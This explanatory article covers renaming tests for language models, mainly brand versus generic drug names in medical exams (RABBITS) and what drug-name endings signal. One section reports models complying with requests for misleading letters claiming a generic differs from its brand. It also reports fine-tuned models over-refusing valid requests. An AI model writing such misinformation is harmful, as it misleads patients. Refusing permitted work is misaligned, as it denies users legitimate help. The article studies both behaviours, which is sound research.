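# Renaming tests: does a language model still answer correctly when the same thing is called by another name?

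## What a renaming test is and how its results are measured

A renaming test checks whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, still answers a question correctly when the question calls the same thing by another name. For example, an exam question might describe a patient who has swallowed a dangerous amount of acetaminophen and offer four treatments, of which acetylcysteine is the right one. The test replaces "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol", a brand name for the same drug, and changes nothing else. Acetylcysteine is still right, so a model that picks it for acetaminophen but not for Tylenol has made a mistake because of the name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a set of test questions called RABBITS from pairs like this, because patients often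 use brand names where exam questions use generic ones.

A renaming test is a paired test in which only a name changes and the correct answer stays the same. A surface form is the string of characters that names something in a text, and its referent is the thing it names, either in the world or in a computer program. "Acetaminophen" and "Tylenol" are co-referring names because they are different surface forms with the same referent. So are "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", an example from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026). The canonical name is the one a reference source treats as standard, such as "Pelé" on Wikipedia, and any other name for the same referent is an alias.

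Nishida and colleagues point out that ordinary exams for language models usually name each thing once, by its canonical name, so a right answer doesn't show whether the model has learned a fact about the thing or can recall it only from one familiar name.

### When one name can stand in for another

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the underlying puzzle in his 1892 article "On Sense and Reference". Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. If a name contributed only its referent to a sentence, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would mean the same as "Hesperus is Hesperus", yet the first reports an astronomical discovery while the second is uninformative. Frege concluded that a name has a reference and also a sense, which is the way the name presents its referent. "Hesperus" presents Venus as a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" presents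 it as a bright body before dawn, and a person can grasp both senses without realising that the names refer to the same planet.

In most sentences this does not prevent substitution. If Hesperus is a planet, then Phosphorus is a planet. But substitution seems to fail in reports of belief. If an ancient observer does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, "She believes that Hesperus shines in the evening" can be true while "She believes that Phosphorus shines in the evening" seems false, even though both names refer to the same thing. Frege argued that a name inside a belief report stands for its usual sense instead of its usual referent, so names with different senses are not interchangeable there. Some later philosophers hold that the report about Phosphorus is true but misleading. On either view, test writers should not rely on swapping names inside belief reports.

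A swap is therefore fair only when the correct answer depends solely on the thing being named. The treatment for an overdose, for example, depends on the drug, whichever name is used for it. But a swap can change the answer to whether the patient *knew* she was taking acetaminophen, since she may have known only that she was taking Tylenol. Swaps are also unfair in questions about the name itself, such as who owns the trademark. In other cases, the answer stays the same but the name makes it easier or harder to find. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) explains that endings such as -pril and -olol indicate a drug's class. Replacing such a name with one that doesn't indicate the class removes a hint.

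### Four ways of changing a name

Researchers change names in test questions in at least four ways. Each way holds something different fixed, so the results are evidence about different things, even when they look alike.

Replacing a name with another name for the same thing leaves every fact about that thing unchanged, but it changes how often the name appears in the training data and any hints the name's parts contain. To answer correctly, the model has to connect the new name with what it has learned about the thing, so the swap tests knowledge as well as reading.

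Replacing a name with an empty placeholder, such as the letter X, removes whatever the model has learned about the name and keeps only the structure of the problem. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used abstract letters in some of their 14,320 prompts. If Savir is probably going to be at the party, then Savir might be at the party, and the same inference holds for a person called A. The method works only when the question contains everything needed to answer it. A question about how to treat a drug overdose, for instance, can't be answered if the drug is called X.

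In a test with a misleading name, the thing's properties stay the same, but parts of its new name suggest something false. For example, a programmer could write a function that multiplies and name it "add". *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, a 2025 paper on how language models identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs, has another example in its title and reports that the models rely too heavily on such names. A drop in accuracy with a misleading name is evidence that the model relies on what the name appears to mean, which a swap between two neutral names could not show.

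Swapping in a different entity changes the referent as well as the name, and keeps only the form of the problem. The new entity also brings different associations, which can raise or lower the score. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses in as few races as possible and changed the horses to bunnies. The answer stays the same because it depends only on the number of animals and the size of each race. The researchers also replaced Taylor Swift with "Lauren" in a question about whether a singer's first show is more likely to flop, or to flop *and* be followed by a tour that sells over a million tickets. Two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone, whoever the singer is. The researchers expected accuracy to rise with the unknown name, because Swift's fame makes the million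 tickets plausible and the wrong option tempting.

### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of questions, and a model gets 800 right with the original names and 760 right with the substituted names. The net drop, meaning accuracy with the original names minus accuracy with the substituted ones, is 4 percentage points. Models that behave very differently can have the same net drop.

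| | 40 answers lost, none gained | 140 answers lost, 100 gained |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both names | 760 | 660 |
| Right under the original name only (*b*) | 40 | 140 |
| Right under the substituted name only (*c*) | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong under both names | 200 | 100 |
| Net drop, (*b* − *c*)/1,000 | 4 points | 4 points |
| Flip rate, (*b* + *c*)/1,000 | 4% | 24% |
| McNemar's statistic, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) | 40 | 6.7 |

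The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model is right under one name and wrong under the other. A model that loses 40 correct answers after renaming and gains none has a flip rate of 4%. A model that loses 140 and gains 100 has the same net drop of 40 but a flip rate of 24%.

Renaming can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though the substituted name is often more obscure. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, what sport José García Castro plays, and it answered baseball. Asked about Pepillo II, an alias of the same man, it correctly answered soccer.

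Losses and gains often cancel out in other kinds of paired test too. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "flips" in a study of compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Accuracy usually moved by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. Overall accuracy typically changed only modestly, while mismatches on individual questions exceeded 23%.

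*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) comes closer to a renaming test by replacing medical terms with everyday equivalents. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, showed no overall drop across three sets of 100 questions, because it lost two points on one set and gained one point on each of the others.

Flip rates from different papers are not always comparable. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, as defined in the table above, and they estimate that including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%. Zhao and Yang count every changed answer. Even the narrower definition combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make the same criticism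 of tests in which a user pushes back against a model's answer. Publishing *b* and *c* separately would solve this problem.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, shows whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If the change of name had no systematic effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The expected number of losses among *b* + *c* flips would then be (*b* + *c*)/2, with a variance of (*b* + *c*)/4. Squaring the difference between the actual and expected numbers of losses and dividing by the variance gives the test statistic, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). Pairs with the same result under both names do not affect this statistic.

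The statistic is 40²/40 = 40 for 40 losses and no gains. It is 40²/240, or about 6.7, for 140 losses and 100 gains. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, at least 6.7 about one time in a hundred, and at least 40 less than once in a billion. The approximation becomes unreliable with ten flips or fewer, and Jiang and colleagues recommend calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly in that case. Researchers who care only about losses can use a one-sided version of the test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) develops for detecting small declines in accuracy.

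The less stable model has the smaller statistic because McNemar's test measures the imbalance between losses and gains, not the total number of flips. A model with 120 losses and 120 gains would score zero despite flipping on 24% of the questions.

A low score also doesn't establish that names make no difference to accuracy, because the test may have been too small. Singh argues that anyone claiming equivalence should declare a margin beforehand and collect enough pairs to rule out a larger difference. The number of pairs required grows in proportion to the flip rate. By Singh's formula, showing that accuracy under two names agrees to within 2 points takes about 620 pairs at a flip rate of 4% and about 3,700 at a flip rate of 24%. Those figures assume that the true difference is zero and allow a one-in-five chance of failing to show equivalence when it exists. A real difference within the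 margin would require more pairs.

### What happens when nothing changes

Some flips happen by chance, not because a name changed. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely candidates, with a setting called temperature controlling how much randomness it uses. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, asking it twice in identical words will produce one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Over many questions, this noise tends to cancel out of the net drop, because accidental losses and gains are about equally frequent, but it always adds to the flip rate, which counts both. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also ask the original questions twice and count the flips.

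Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely word, makes its answers more consistent, but they can still change when a trial is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes repeated trials in which language models acted as evaluation judges. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini flipped its verdict 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At temperature 0, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%.

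The remaining flips probably come from arithmetic. Servers process many requests together, and the way they group the calculations slightly changes how numbers are rounded. A tiny difference can change one word, which then affects the rest of the answer. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured this at temperature 0 with Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model from 2025, on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Restarting the system and repeating the questions changed 1.38% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 1.72%. The flips disappeared when Rane switched to software that performs the arithmetic identically however the server groups the requests.

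One rerun is too few for a baseline. Rane restarted the system to obtain three runs, and the number of flips between any two of them ranged from 25 to 62. A researcher who saw only the pair with 25 flips would underestimate the noise and attribute some of it to the new name, so Rane recommends at least three runs. The baseline should also come from the same model and the same questions as the renaming test. Server changes that should not have affected answers flipped at most 0.41% of them on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with short answers, but between 4.5% and 6.5% on a set of long mathematics problems, where there are many points at which one altered word can make the solution go wrong.

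If the baseline flip rate is 1.7%, a flip rate of 24% leaves about 22 percentage points to attribute to the change of name, compared with about 10 if the baseline is roughly 14%, as it was for the judges at temperature 1. The example of 40 losses and no gains is a little unrealistic, since noise would normally add a few gains.

Repeating each question also makes the measurement of the net drop more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that arises when a model answers the same question differently from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first kind. On a programming exam with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 points if they are compared as if they had answered different questions. Matching their answers question by question lowers this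 to 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang was comparing different models, but the same reasoning applies to one model tested under two names, and small renaming tests benefit the most.

### Controls

Three controls decide whether a net drop or a high flip rate can count as evidence about names at all.

Experts have to check the swaps, because otherwise a question broken by a bad swap can be mistaken for a failure by the model. In preparing RABBITS, Gallifant and colleagues found that automatic replacement had turned the combination drug trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", half brand name and half generic. Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader from one title to another, can also produce bad swaps. For example, a book's title may redirect to its author, and a question about the author's birthplace makes no sense if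 it names the book instead. Nishida and colleagues therefore selected by hand the 33 types of redirect that connect different names for the same thing.

A renaming test also needs to check whether the model can match the names when asked directly. A model that cannot connect Tylenol with acetaminophen is like Frege's ancient observer, and its wrong answer about Tylenol may reflect only a gap in vocabulary. If it can match the names but still gets the Tylenol question wrong, it has failed to use the connection. That failure is more interesting, and it bears on the philosophical dispute over understanding. Gallifant and colleagues ran this control with multiple-choice questions, which set a fairly low bar because a model can sometimes pick the right name by eliminating the others.

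Finally, researchers should compare how often each name occurs in the training data. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was associated with both the frequency of the name in the question and the combined frequency of all names for the same thing, so a thorough comparison needs both counts. They could obtain these counts because some of the models they tested have public training data. For most commercial models, researchers have to estimate the counts from public collections of text. If every swap replaces a common name with a rare one, even careful counts may not separate the effect of changing the name from the effect of the new name's rarity. Swaps from rare names to common ones help distinguish the two effects.

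## Brand and generic drug names in medical exam questions

The best-known renaming test is RABBITS, the set of drug questions introduced above. Gallifant and colleagues released it in June 2024 with results for 23 models from 2023 and the first half of 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The questions are multiple-choice with four options and come from MedQA, which follows the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, which draws on entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India.

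### From 6,961 brand names to one per drug

The researchers took the drug names from RxNorm, a US National Library of Medicine vocabulary that links the different names for each drug. A standard RxNorm name gives the ingredient, strength and form, as in "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", and the branded version adds the brand. RxNorm supplied 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names. Some of the brand names, such as "today" and "perform", are also ordinary English words. After removing such names, the researchers had 581 generic names and 4,297 brand names.

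A script then searched the questions and answer options for these names and replaced each one with its counterpart. Two physicians reviewed the results and found many bad swaps besides the half-converted combination drugs mentioned earlier. The script had inserted brand names of animal drugs and put the names of skin creams into questions about intravenous drugs. It had also replaced words such as "insulin", "copper" and "caffeine", which often refer to something in the patient's body or diet.

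To clean up the list, Gallifant and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each brand's main ingredient was the paired generic and whether it was mainly for human use. This removed 1,247 brands. A physician then chose one brand for each remaining generic from another language model's suggestions, which produced 525 one-to-one pairs. The team then reran the script with these pairs, and the physicians discarded any question that the new name still made ambiguous or inconsistent. They kept 378 of the 1,271 MedQA questions and 348 of the 4,180 MedMCQA questions.

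Almost every swap replaced a generic name with a brand name, because exam writers prefer generic names. The researchers counted 816 generic names and 5 brand names in MedQA, and 626 generic names and 24 brand names in MedMCQA. They therefore reported results only for generic-to-brand swaps.

### Accuracy before and after the swap

Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. Gallifant and colleagues give the range as 1 to 10% in both the June and November 2024 versions of their paper, but the June tables show a wider spread. Two of the 23 models improved, and on MedMCQA alone three models lost between 11 and 13 points. The table below shows the accuracy of ten of the models with the original names and then with brand names.

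| Model | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | Average net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 92.3 → 89.9 | 91.7 → 88.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 → 88.4 | 90.5 → 86.5 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 79.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 → 73.0 | 68.1 → 73.9 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1 → 72.8 | 78.2 → 66.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8 → 55.0 | 59.2 → 52.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.4 → 74.1 | 77.9 → 71.6 | 3.8 |
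| Qwen2-7B | 59.0 → 53.7 | 63.5 → 55.2 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5 → 53.4 | 72.4 → 60.3 | 8.5 |
| Command R+ | 60.3 → 56.6 | 61.5 → 49.1 | 8.0 |

In the most quoted result, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. This 6.9-point drop is the average of a small drop on MedQA and a very large one on MedMCQA.

The table in Gallifant and colleagues' paper only weakly supports their conclusion that the larger open models, though more accurate, are also more sensitive to the swap. The larger Llama 3 model lost slightly more than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen2 model lost 3 points less than the smaller one, and the three Mistral models all lost about 6 points whatever their size. The clearest evidence for the conclusion is from Llama 2, where the 70-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.6. But the smaller model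 started at 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had few correct answers to lose.

The seven commercial models lost 1.6 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the sixteen open ones. This contrast may be less reliable than it looks, because the commercial models' rankings suggest a problem in how some of them were run or scored. GPT-3.5 scored 97% with the original names, ahead of the stronger GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost ten points.

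### Sampling error

With about 350 questions per exam, a drop of a few points can be luck. The published totals don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but they limit both numbers. On MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B went from 272 right answers to 232. It originally got 76 wrong, so it can have gained at most 76 right answers and lost at most 116. Even in that case, McNemar's statistic would be 40²/192, or 8.3, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the drop is hard to attribute to chance.

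The same model's drop on MedQA, from 284 right answers to 275, may not be statistically significant. If it gained as few as seven right answers while losing sixteen, the statistic would be 3.5, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The 95% margin of error for a model's average over both exams is about ±2.3 points if 10% of the pairs flip, and about ±3.6 points if 24% do. The drops of 2.6 points for GPT-4 and 2.9 points for GPT-4o are therefore borderline at best, while the 8-point drops for Phi-3-medium and Command R+ are far outside the margin.

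Of the 23 models, 21 got worse, and this agreement is stronger evidence than most of the individual drops. But all the models answered the same questions, so a few awkward swaps that the physicians missed could have lowered every model's score.

### Matching two names and using the match

The result was surprising because the larger open models and the commercial ones scored over 97% when Gallifant and colleagues asked them to match each brand name with its generic. Google's safety filters blocked this part of the test for the Gemini models. The researchers concluded that the models might be drawing on memorised questions instead of reasoning about the drugs.

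A model that matches 97% of the name pairs could still lose several points because it doesn't know the other 3%. The MedQA questions contain about two swapped names each, and the MedMCQA questions slightly fewer, so 5 or 6% of the questions would contain at least one name the model doesn't recognise. If it got all of those wrong, it would lose 4 or 5 points, which is as much as the average model lost. The real loss from ignorance is probably smaller, because a model can often answer without knowing every drug in the question, but an average drop of 4 points does not by itself prove that models fail to use matches they know.

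Llama-3-70B's 11.5-point drop on MedMCQA is better evidence. If the model matched 97% of the names, unrecognised names could explain only about half of that drop, so it must also have missed questions containing only names it could match. To settle this, researchers could exclude, for each model, any question with a name it failed to match, then compare the two versions of each remaining question.

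### Whether contamination explains the drop

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that contamination partly explains the fragility. Exam questions circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them and learned to repeat the answers. Because the training data of most models is secret, the researchers searched Dolma, a public training dataset of 3.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), for runs of eight tokens that also occur in the exams. They reported overlap of 99.21% for the MedQA test set and 34.13% for the MedMCQA questions.

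Replacing drug names lowered scores more on MedMCQA than on MedQA for 20 of the 23 models, with average drops of 5.4 and 2.4 points. MedQA is the more contaminated exam, so its drop should have been the larger one if new names disrupt a model's recall of memorised questions. The researchers take the result to support contamination as the explanation, presumably because a model that has seen a question often enough can still recognise it after a word or two has changed. That is possible, but contamination would then explain both why scores drop and why they drop less where contamination is highest. The overlap figures can't show whether a new name disrupted recall or the model recognised the question anyway.

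A simpler explanation is the length of the questions. A typical MedQA question gives a patient's age, symptoms and test results over several sentences, whereas many MedMCQA questions are a single line. In a one-line question the drug name may be the only clue, so replacing it lowers accuracy more.

Question length may also have inflated the overlap figures. A long question contains many runs of eight tokens, including stock phrases such as "comes to the physician because of", while a very short question may contain none. If one shared run was enough to count a question as contaminated, nearly every MedQA question would count, even if Dolma contained none of them in full.

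The researchers also tested OLMo-1.7-7B, an open model trained only on Dolma. Its accuracy did not drop on MedQA but fell from 40.9% to 37.9% on MedMCQA, which matches the pattern in the other models. However, its MedQA score was only 31.2%, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so it was doing little better than guessing and its accuracy had little room to fall when the drug names changed.

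The low score is also hard to reconcile with the contamination account. OLMo's training data overlapped with 99% of the MedQA test set, and if the model had memorised those questions with their answers, it should have scored far higher. On MedMCQA, a net loss of ten questions would be statistically significant by the usual test only if no more than seven or eight of OLMo's answers went from wrong to right when the drug names were swapped.

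A comparison of Llama 3 with versions that other developers had trained further for medicine gives stronger evidence for memorisation. These versions led a public ranking of medical models in June 2024. With the original drug names, one of them scored 85%, compared with 60% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it was based on. With brand names, the scores were 70% and 53%, so the improvement was about a third smaller. This would be expected if the model had partly learned the wording of the exams, but it could also happen if the extra training had taught it real facts about drugs under their generic names.

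### Rare names and new questions

RABBITS can't separate the effect of changing a name from the effect of using a rarer one. The median generic name appears 136,682 times in Dolma, and the median brand name 698 times. The gap is probably smaller among the pairs in the test, because those counts include many obscure brands that the physician left out. Still, nearly every swap replaced a common name with a less common one. Brand names also usually lack the class endings that Ai2 found models use as a shortcut.

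A later experiment avoided contamination almost entirely by using new questions. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, wrote 3,168 multiple-choice questions about drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2024, and made a brand-name and a generic-name version. GPT-4o answered 77.3% correctly with generic names. *TxAgent* does not give GPT-4o's brand-name score in the text, but the variance it reports across the original, brand and generic versions implies about 70%. A gap of about 7 points on that many questions is far too large to be sampling error, and the model could not have memorised questions that did not exist when it was trained, so a name can affect accuracy without any contamination.

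However, this doesn't show that GPT-4o failed to use a brand-generic match it knew, because it may never have seen many of the brand names. A drug has a generic name throughout its clinical trials, while its brand name often becomes public only around the time of approval. Reports on donanemab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, had appeared for years before it went on sale in the US as Kisunla in 2024.

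Gao and colleagues built a system, also called TxAgent, from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. It looks drugs up in official databases before it answers, instead of relying on memory. It scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names, which suggests that a model with access to drug labels answers accurately with either kind of name.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced the drug's name in 626 questions with a description of what it does and when doctors prescribe it. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right answer 85.3% of the time, but it both identified the drug and answered correctly only 20.1% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 85.9% and about 48%. Models can evidently answer many such questions from the options and context alone, so the drug's name makes no difference to those. A small net drop in accuracy over a whole exam may therefore hide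 a much larger drop on the questions that depend on knowing the drug.

### Letters that treat one drug as two

Several of the RABBITS researchers later tested how models respond to requests that treat two names for the same drug as if they were different drugs. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. If asked for a letter telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, a model that uses what it knows should point out that they are the same drug.

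This measures whether a model will use the match between a drug's brand and generic names without being reminded to. It isn't strictly a renaming test, because no question appears in two versions with the same correct answer.

The researchers chose 50 drugs ranging from very common to rare and tested five models: GPT-4 from June 2023, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies by whether the model had complied and whether it had explained the mistake. On a sample of 50 replies, its labels matched those of two human reviewers 98% of the time.

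All three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

Small changes to the request led to many more refusals. When the models were told they could refuse, GPT-4o did so in 31 of the 50 cases and GPT-4 in 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. When they were also asked to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 times and correctly explained that the drugs were the same. Llama3-70B rose to 46 refusals and GPT-4o-mini to 31. Llama3-8B also refused more often, but in 33 cases it gave no correct reason.

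The 47 correct explanations seem to show that the two strongest models had already learned which names matched, but how strongly they show this depends on the exact wording of the hint. Chen and colleagues describe the hint in their methods as an instruction to recall the relationship, but write in their discussion that they explicitly told the models the names referred to the same drug. If the hint stated the match, the models could have explained it correctly without having learned it beforehand.

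Their fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples in which a larger model had refused such a request, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini went from 12 refusals to 100, and from 5 correct explanations to 79. Llama3-8B went from 30 refusals to 99, and from no correct explanations to 70. The examples can't have taught the models which cancer drugs were the same, so the models must already have had most of that knowledge without using it. The training also carried over to places with two names and to writers and their pseudonyms.

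Alternatively, the models may have merely learned to answer any request of this form by saying that the two things are the same. Chen and colleagues checked for excessive refusal with 20 reasonable requests, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. They consider this an acceptable balance, and scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. Still, refusing a quarter or more of valid requests is a real drawback, and 20 cases are too few to measure the refusal rate well.

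The recalls also show that the original request could be reasonable. A brand-name product and its generic have the same active ingredient but may come from different factories and contain different fillers, so a warning about one may not apply to the other. A model could write the letter as if the user had heard of a fault in one manufacturer's product. It could also treat the request as a writing exercise, without checking whether the claim was true. A high compliance rate is therefore evidence that models followed the instruction without checking it, but only indirect evidence of how they connect the two names.

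### Models of 2025 and 2026

No published test appears to have measured accuracy with brand and generic drug names on models released in 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues suggest that models which reason at length before answering may be better at resisting false requests, but they did not test any. Reasoning at length might also help with RABBITS, since a model that first writes down the generic name turns the swapped question back into the original.

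In the closest recent work, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models by eight developers to see which mental health treatments the models recommend to clinicians, relatives and patients. They used no answer key, because experts disagree about the right treatment, and they counted a drug's brand and generic names as the same recommendation. Zhao and Yang's test of GPT-4.1-nano did measure accuracy but did not systematically swap drug names.

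## What a drug's name tells a model about the drug

"Propranolol" and "Inderal" are names for the same drug, but only "propranolol" partly indicates what it does. The ending -olol marks it as a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. A model that answers an exam question correctly when the drug is called "propranolol" but not when it is called "Inderal" may have inferred the drug's class from the ending and learned little about the drug itself.

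### Class endings in generic names

The World Health Organization (WHO) selects the international generic names of drugs and had chosen about 9,300 of them by 2017. According to WHO's *Guidance on the use of international nonproprietary names (INNs) for pharmaceutical substances* (2017), a name usually combines an invented beginning with an ending that related drugs share. The ending -cillin marks relatives of penicillin, while -olol marks beta blockers and -pril marks ACE inhibitors, both of which lower blood pressure. A few classes share a beginning instead, such as cef- for one family of antibiotics. The system is meant to let doctors and pharmacists recognise a drug's class from its name.

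Brand names usually lack this information by design. FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) advises companies not to put an official class ending in its usual place in a brand name. The wrong ending would suggest properties the drug doesn't have, and even the right one could lead to many similar names that people mix up.

The parts of a generic name don't always indicate something about the drug. WHO does not change long-established names such as morphine and codeine. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, checked a random sample of 71 generic names against WHO's list of endings. Of these, 28 were either missing from the list or recorded as lacking the preferred ending, which suggests that up to 40% of generic names don't follow the system properly.

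### Invented drugs with real endings

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up drugs to find out what models infer from an ending alone. They began with 653 real drugs, one for each class ending on the American Medical Association's list. For ampicillin, for example, they made an invented drug with the same ending, dimicillin, and a wholly invented word, dimiglimto. They searched Google to make sure that none of the invented drugs was real.

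The ten models they tested date from 2024 to 2026. Four are general models from large developers: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B. Three are small general models: Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of which reasons at length before answering. The other three, MedGemma 1.5, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3, are small models with extra medical training.

In the multiple-choice test, the question was "What is dimicillin?" The options were the definition that matches the name's ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open test, the models had to say whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each reply treated the drug as real, and its judgments matched human labels for 92% of a sample of 300.

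Models were consistently more likely to choose the class definition, or to treat the drug as real, for names like dimicillin than for words like dimiglimto. In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and the two Gemini models. In the open test, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1 did worst and often accepted even wholly invented words as medicines. Some models also described "tablecillin" as a medicine, even though it starts with a familiar word. Asking models to reason before answering made them reject more invented drugs, but also slightly more real ones.

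It is unclear how reliably each ending has this effect. Mo and colleagues tested two of the small models on every ending, attaching each to ten invented beginnings. They report in the main text that few endings produced consistent results, but in the appendix that many did. The most consistent endings included those of cancer drugs that block particular proteins.

Trained pharmacists also infer an unfamiliar drug's class from the ending of its name. WHO adds about 160 names a year, so no model can know every real drug, and "some kind of penicillin" is a sensible guess about dimicillin. But a careful pharmacist would presumably also say that she had never heard of the drug, which models seldom did. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented drug as real in the open test, it expressed uncertainty in 2% of its replies, compared with 27% for OLMo 3 and 34% for Meditron3. Mo and colleagues didn't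 test pharmacists, though, and Bryan and colleagues argue that inconsistent endings make generic names hard to interpret, so people might do worse than this comparison assumes.

The researchers also checked the claims in 70 replies that treated an invented drug as real. In 55 of them, at least some of the information came from real drugs, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for an alias or brand name of a real drug. A renaming test catches the reverse error, where a model fails to connect two names for the same drug, but it doesn't catch this one.

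Some recent models are much better at rejecting invented names, at least in biology. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) gave 57 models 200 invented species names and allowed them to answer "NA". Models described between 0.5% and 92% of the species as if they existed. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, rejected at least 96% of the names, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, rejected 8%. The same models could do worse with drugs, however, because a species name may not contain as strong a clue as -cillin.

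### Separating the stem from the ending

A model might call ampicillin an antibiotic because it has learned about ampicillin, or merely because the name ends in -cillin. Tests with invented drugs don't show which explanation holds for real drugs, but Mo and colleagues separated the two by replacing each part of a real name in turn. They call the ending that marks a drug's class the "affix" and the rest of the name the "stem", although WHO uses "stem" for the ending.

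Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the correct definition of ampicillin:

| Name | Stem | Ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | 0.90 |
| dimicillin | invented | real | 0.70 |
| ampiglimto | real | invented | 0.25 |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented | 0.20 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 over the wholly invented word. Three scores divide up this total:

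- The affix score is the share that the ending produces alone: (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.71.
- The stem score is the share that the stem produces alone: (0.25 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.07.
- The whole-name score is the share that appears only when the real stem and ending occur together: (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.25 + 0.20)/0.70 = 0.21.

If the two parts simply added up, the full name would reach 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.75. The remaining 0.15 is evidence that the model has learned something about ampicillin in particular. The three scores always sum to 1, apart from rounding.

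Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten invented versions of the name. They assigned a drug to the highest-scoring category if its score was at least 0.1 above the next, so the drug in this example would count as affix-driven. They classed a drug as having no signal if its real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1. In the open test, they used the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No".

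They ran this analysis on the standard version of OLMo 3 7B (2025), Qwen2.5-7B (2024), and Meditron3, which is Qwen2.5-7B with further medical training. The table shows the share of the 653 drugs in each category.

| Model and test | Whole name | Affix | No signal | Stem or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, multiple choice | 18% | 18% | 59% | 5% |
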